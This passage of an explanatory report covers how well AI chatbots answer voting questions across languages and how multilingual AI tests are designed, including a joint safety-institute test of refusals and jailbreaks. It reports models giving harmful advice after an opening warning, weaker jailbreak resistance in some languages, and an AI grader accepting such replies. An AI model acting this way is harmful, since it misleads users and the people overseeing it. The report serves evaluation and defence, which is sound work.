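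Questions written locally avoid this problem but make scores harder to compare across languages. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that if the German questions come from a driving test and the French ones from another subject, a difference in scores may only mean that one subject is harder. This is easier to avoid with voting than with most topics, because an English speaker and a Spanish speaker in Tucson face the same rules. Testers can ask about one rule in both languages and hold both answers to the same standard.

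Some languages would still be hard to test. M-GATE, the translation and grammar benchmark, covers only languages with one widely accepted written standard. Burkert and colleagues left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two alphabets, because educated speakers could reasonably disagree about what counts as an error. A civic test could still include Kurdish, since graders would be checking for a deadline, not perfect grammar, but the testers would have to say which variety they used.

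### What a good civic test needs

The 2026 audit by de la Fuente and colleagues has several features of a good test, such as matching questions in both languages and a written list of what a complete answer to each question contains. But it asked each question once, covered two languages and tested only free versions. The table sets out what a fuller test would include.

| What testers would do | Why it matters |
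|---|---|
| Have speakers of each language write some of the questions, then translate all of them into the other languages | Picks up what each community asks while keeping the languages comparable |
| Grade each answer against a list of required details | A test that counts only false statements misses omissions |
| Ask every question several times, on different days | A chatbot can answer the same question differently |
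| Leave the state or country out of some questions | Shows whether the model guesses the place from the language |
| Record whether the model searched the web and what it linked to | Separates a missing search from a badly written answer |
| Include questions spoken by real people with different accents and dialects | Typed questions miss speech recognition errors |
| Publish results for each language and for free and paid versions | An average can hide the language or version that does worst |

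The test also has to be large enough. With 150 questions per language, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's 7-point drop in Spanish is about 8 points either way, so the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 15 points. Four times as many questions would halve the margin. Repeating the same 150 would average out variation in the model's answers, but wouldn't show how it does on other questions.

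Collecting the answers is cheap. At the audit's average prices, asking 150 questions five times each in six languages would cost about $790 for GPT-5.5 and $77 for DeepSeek. Grading costs more. Assuming five minutes per answer, the 4,500 answers from one model would take 375 hours to grade, and the graders would have to read the language and know the election rules. Having a model grade the answers first could save time, but an international test of AI safety has shown how unreliable that can be.

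### The safety institutes' joint test

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested whether models refuse harmful requests equally well in different languages. They gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to about 700 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. People who knew each language then judged whether the replies were acceptable.

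On average, 85.1 percent of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. English usually did slightly better than the other languages, which all came within about 10 to 15 points of it. Both models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili only about half the replies were acceptable for at least one of them. On privacy, however, English was about 8 points behind the best other language for one model and 14 points behind for the other.

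The lessons about method are more useful for a civic test. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation isn't enough. One prompt tried to get the models to break copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese replies by the rules that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016, so the models had no legal reason to refuse. Questions about elections would go wrong in the same way if testers translated them without checking the local law.

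The institutes also had a third model judge the replies and compared its verdicts with people's. They disagreed on 18.9 percent of replies in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. Most often, the reply opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice, and the model accepted it because of the warning. A model that grades voting answers could make a similar mistake with an answer that tells the voter to check with her county and then gives her an outdated deadline.

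The results are limited because the institutes ran the tests only once per language and had few people to judge the replies in most languages. Both models are also now old, and none of the test categories covered voting information.

### Who gets to run the tests?

A country can take part in a joint exercise without being able to repeat it. In all three joint exercises that the institutes have published, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Kenya, the only African member, moved from judging replies to designing tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no published record shows it running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have run one.

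Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or access to models never got beyond partial independence. For example, a Kenyan group that tested Swahili election answers using free credits from an AI company would be only partly independent, because the company could withdraw the credits after an embarrassing result. More credits would let more people take part but wouldn't solve that problem. Adan and colleagues argue that testers also need control over what they test, how they test it and what they publish.

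Small tests of downloadable models need far fewer resources. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small Llama model on 75 harmful requests in English and on machine translations of them in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 across 375 attempts in the other languages. The whole test, which originally included 25 more requests per language, took about two hours on a consumer computer.

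With zero out of 75, the true English rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The test's weak point is that software both translated and judged, which the joint exercise warns against. A local university could run such a test as a first check and have speakers review the replies it flags, but it could not test proprietary models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini this way.

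### The pledge in New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, AI companies promised to improve how they assess AI systems across languages, cultures and local contexts. The promise is part of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, voluntary agreements that the Indian government announced, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). There are two commitments, and the participants include leading global AI companies and Indian developers, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The other commitment concerns data on how people use AI.

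The multilingual pledge is vague about what counts as keeping it, so a company could meet it with another translated exam. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* gives the next summit as the deadline for publishing the data on AI use but describes no deadline for the multilingual work. It expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7.

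Public accounts of what the participants have done since February are hard to find. Some companies publish scores by language, as Anthropic does for 15 languages, but a voter cannot tell from a high exam score whether an answer about her ballot is complete.

Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil society groups and universities, call the pledge an essential first step but worry that it will become a box-ticking exercise. They want independent testers, regular publication of detailed results, and protection from legal threats for researchers who probe models in good faith. Some companies already give researchers access, but the companies choose who tests them. A test about polling places needs only the chatbot that the public already uses, so a company would have little reason to object that opening its models to everyone also helps people who want to misuse them.

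Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with community health workers in India to build Samiksha, a set of tests for AI systems. The workers told them which terms people use for their symptoms and how long an answer they want. Bilingual poll workers and court interpreters could help write similar tests about voting, since they hear the questions people ask.

### Will better models close the gap anyway?

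De la Fuente and colleagues want developers to make closing the language gap a goal of its own. They argue that most of the Spanish gap comes from models omitting information rather than lacking it, so it probably won't disappear as models improve.

General progress has clearly helped speakers of small languages, as the narrowing gap on M-GATE shows. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of web text. Newer models are making up for some of the shortage of text in small languages, which matters because a model that can barely write Fijian can't give a complete answer in it.

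Spanish is a different case. By the time of the audit, the leading models had almost closed the gap on exams, but their answers about voting were still 16 points worse in Spanish than in English. The audit does offer some hope that general progress in models will narrow this gap. The three models that did best in English lost about 13 points on average in Spanish, while the other three lost 20. However, Gemini, which came second in English, weakens this pattern.

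A chatbot that gave complete Spanish answers 95 percent of the time could not have a gap of more than 5 points, so if models become nearly perfect at this task, the gap will close even if nobody works on it specifically. De la Fuente and colleagues are right that better exam scores don't guarantee better voting answers, but one audit from one month can't show that the gap will last. Putting the same questions to the models that have replaced those six would test this directly.

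### What developers could change now

Developers could train models on examples of complete Spanish answers and refuse to release a version whose Spanish score falls too far below its English score. If the chatbot turns out to omit information because it doesn't search, a simpler change would be to make it search whenever someone asks about voting, in any language, though each search adds a little cost and delay.

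Developers can also supply chatbots with facts from a maintained database, as OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged to do with Democracy Works. The chatbot then doesn't have to rely on web pages that may be out of date, so this should help most with errors such as Arizona's outdated signature deadline. It would help less with omissions, because the model can still leave out important details. De la Fuente and colleagues add that these partnerships concentrate on major national elections, which leaves out many primaries and local contests. No published audit appears to have measured whether the partnerships improved the Spanish answers.

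Their other advice is that chatbots should admit uncertainty. The models often answered without any caveat when the rule had changed recently or depended on the voter's situation. Adding a vague warning to every answer would be no better, since voters would learn to ignore it. A useful warning would be specific. For example, a chatbot could tell an Arizona voter that the deadline changed for 2024 to 2026 and that her county can confirm the date.

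Elswah and colleagues recommend that when social media companies remove a post, they tell the user which rule it broke, whether a person or a program made the decision, whether the program was trained on the post's language, and how to appeal. Companies often don't translate their rules. Detailed explanations could help people who post abuse avoid the filters, but Elswah and colleagues argue that secrecy has a similar effect, because users who don't trust the process disguise their words.

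They also want companies to judge moderators by accuracy instead of the number of posts they review, and to train them for longer than the usual two weeks. They argue that companies should train filters on posts that speakers wrote themselves and test the filters separately for each regional variety. Language researchers in these regions have already built suitable collections, but few companies seem to use them. These proposals come from interviews and discussions, and nobody has compared a platform's error rates before and after adopting them. Better training and support for moderators would cost the most, and these markets bring the companies little revenue.

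### Making official pages easier to use

Election offices already write much of what chatbots repeat. In answers to the audit's ordinary questions, government sites supplied 5,806 of 9,757 citations, or 60 percent. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore advise offices to remove or label outdated pages and PDFs, make current ones readable by search software, and regularly ask chatbots common questions. Offices can report any errors they find to the developer.

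The audit gives a rough idea of where clearer pages would help. In Arizona, no model gave complete answers more than 70 percent of the time, and only 23 points separated the best from the worst. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that current information was hard for every model to find. Scores ranged from 30 to 83 percent in Ohio and from 27 to 87 percent in North Carolina. Some models could evidently find and use the rules in those states, so better models would probably help more there than clearer pages.

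Translating official pages is less certain to reduce chatbot errors, because a good model can read an English page and answer in Spanish. No one seems to have tested whether adding an official Spanish page improves the Spanish answers. An office could test this by translating a random half of its pages and asking chatbots about all of them before and after. Even if the answers didn't improve, voters could check them against the translated page if the chatbot linked to it.

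All this work falls on offices that earn nothing from chatbots and often have few staff. A clerk can correct her own page within minutes but can't make a company's software read it. Languages such as Navajo would also need recordings.

### Models and data built by speakers

Some groups build their own tools rather than wait for the largest companies. Lelapa AI, a South African company, makes a small language model and speech software for African languages. It also helped to create AfroBench, which tests models in 64 African languages on 15 kinds of task. In an article on the company's blog, *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?*, Shikwambane (2026) reports that models trained for one task can beat large general ones in languages with little data. The article gives no scores to support this, and the company sells specialised tools.

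The claim is plausible for a narrow job such as transcribing isiZulu phone calls. It is less convincing for chatbots, because Aya Expanse, the model designed for many languages, fell far behind general models in Mongolian. Bhatia and colleagues suggest an intermediate approach, with smaller models that each cover a family of related languages.

Some governments have paid for their own models. Singapore's SEA-LION is designed for Southeast Asian languages, and later versions build on open-weight models from larger companies. Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, includes Romansh and Swiss German. Its developers also published details of the training data, so outsiders can check what the model learned from. Neither model matches the strongest commercial ones in general ability, but a public office can run them on its own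 computers, adapt them and keep using them if a supplier changes its prices.

A shortage of computing power limits what communities can do alone. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power. They also cite Masakhane, an African-led research community, as an example of what locally controlled research can achieve. Its members have built translation data and tests for languages that large companies had neglected, and other developers can use that work.

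Some communities don't want to share their data freely. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from Māori speakers and used them to build a speech recogniser. It controls the recordings through a licence that is based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, and allows uses that benefit Māori people. Supporters of this approach argue that speakers should decide who profits from their language, especially where governments once punished children for speaking it. They also fear that an outside company will use the language to build a product and sell it to speakers, who won't be able to change it.

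Supporters of open data argue that developers can't improve their systems in a language they have no data for. If the best Māori recordings stay out of the leading models, speakers who use ordinary phones and chatbots may get worse service. The dispute is over whether companies would use the data well, and a community can't easily take its data back once a model has been trained on it. A licence can settle part of the dispute by letting a company use recordings for agreed purposes in return for better service, payment or both. How well the community can enforce those terms depends on its ability to discover a breach and pay for a lawsuit.

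### What the law can require

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to report, for each official language of the member states, how many people moderate content, what qualifications they have, and how accurate the moderation software is. They must also assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, taking regional and linguistic differences into account.

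These reports reveal neglect, but the companies calculate the accuracy figures themselves, and the number of moderators doesn't show how often their decisions are right. The language breakdown also leaves out the languages of many immigrants. Platforms don't have to report figures for Kurdish in Germany, for example.

The EU's AI Act applies less directly to voting information. Its strict rules on training data cover high-risk systems, which include those intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A general chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline would probably fall outside that category, even if the error keeps her from voting, because it isn't intended to influence voting.

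American law has no equivalent of the European reporting duty. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that state laws and bills on advanced AI mostly concern catastrophes, such as mass casualties or major cyberattacks. They want lawmakers to require risk assessments that also cover elections, and to encourage companies to share data with independent researchers.

Overton goes further and wants the law to require developers to look for and reduce racial harms to democracy that they could reasonably foresee. Developers and users of these systems would assess the effects on racial groups before and after release, submit to independent audits and publish the disparities. People would review the ballot signatures and voter registrations that software flags. The federal government, state attorneys general or private citizens could sue, and AI companies could not claim platforms' legal immunity for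 users' posts.

In the United States, the First Amendment limits how far such laws can go, because it protects speech from government interference and many courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform's moderation choices are expression, and that Texas could not regulate them to correct the mix of opinions online. A law that ordered platforms to leave up more posts in African American English would probably meet the same objection. A law that required companies to publish their error rates by dialect would interfere less with what they show, though companies could still challenge it as forced speech.

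States have more room to restrict misleading information about how to vote. Overton cites a 2018 Supreme Court opinion under which states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about requirements and procedures. But such a ban would not cover accidental omissions, such as a missing deadline, which were the most common fault in the Spanish answers.

Under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a voter who challenges a public agency's software must prove that officials meant to discriminate, so a higher rejection rate for Black voters' ballots is not enough by itself. Courts also apply their strictest review to government rules that treat people differently by race, so a county that set a looser signature test for Black voters would probably lose in court. The county would face less legal risk if it measured errors for every group and improved the test for everyone.

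Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires covered places to give voters equal information in listed languages. Lawmakers could also require any chatbot that a public office buys to give equally complete information in each of those languages. This would help Spanish and Vietnamese speakers but not speakers of African American English, which Section 203 doesn't cover.

Overton responds to constitutional objections by arguing that lawmakers write rules around constitutional limits in other fields, such as policing and land use, and that private companies don't face the same limits as governments. Other critics would rather keep AI out of elections altogether, because they fear that a set of principles will make harmful systems look respectable. Overton expects politicians and companies to adopt AI anyway to gain an advantage over their rivals, and thinks rules will do more good than a ban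 that everyone ignores. He accepts that he may have to change his mind if companies keep failing to act.

One of his proposals, which needs no new law, is for public bodies to buy AI systems only from companies that test them before release and let independent experts monitor them afterwards. An election office choosing a phone system could ask each supplier for its error rates for callers with Spanish, Navajo or Southern Black accents, and reject any supplier that hasn't measured them. A small county has little bargaining power, but a state that buys for all its counties has more.
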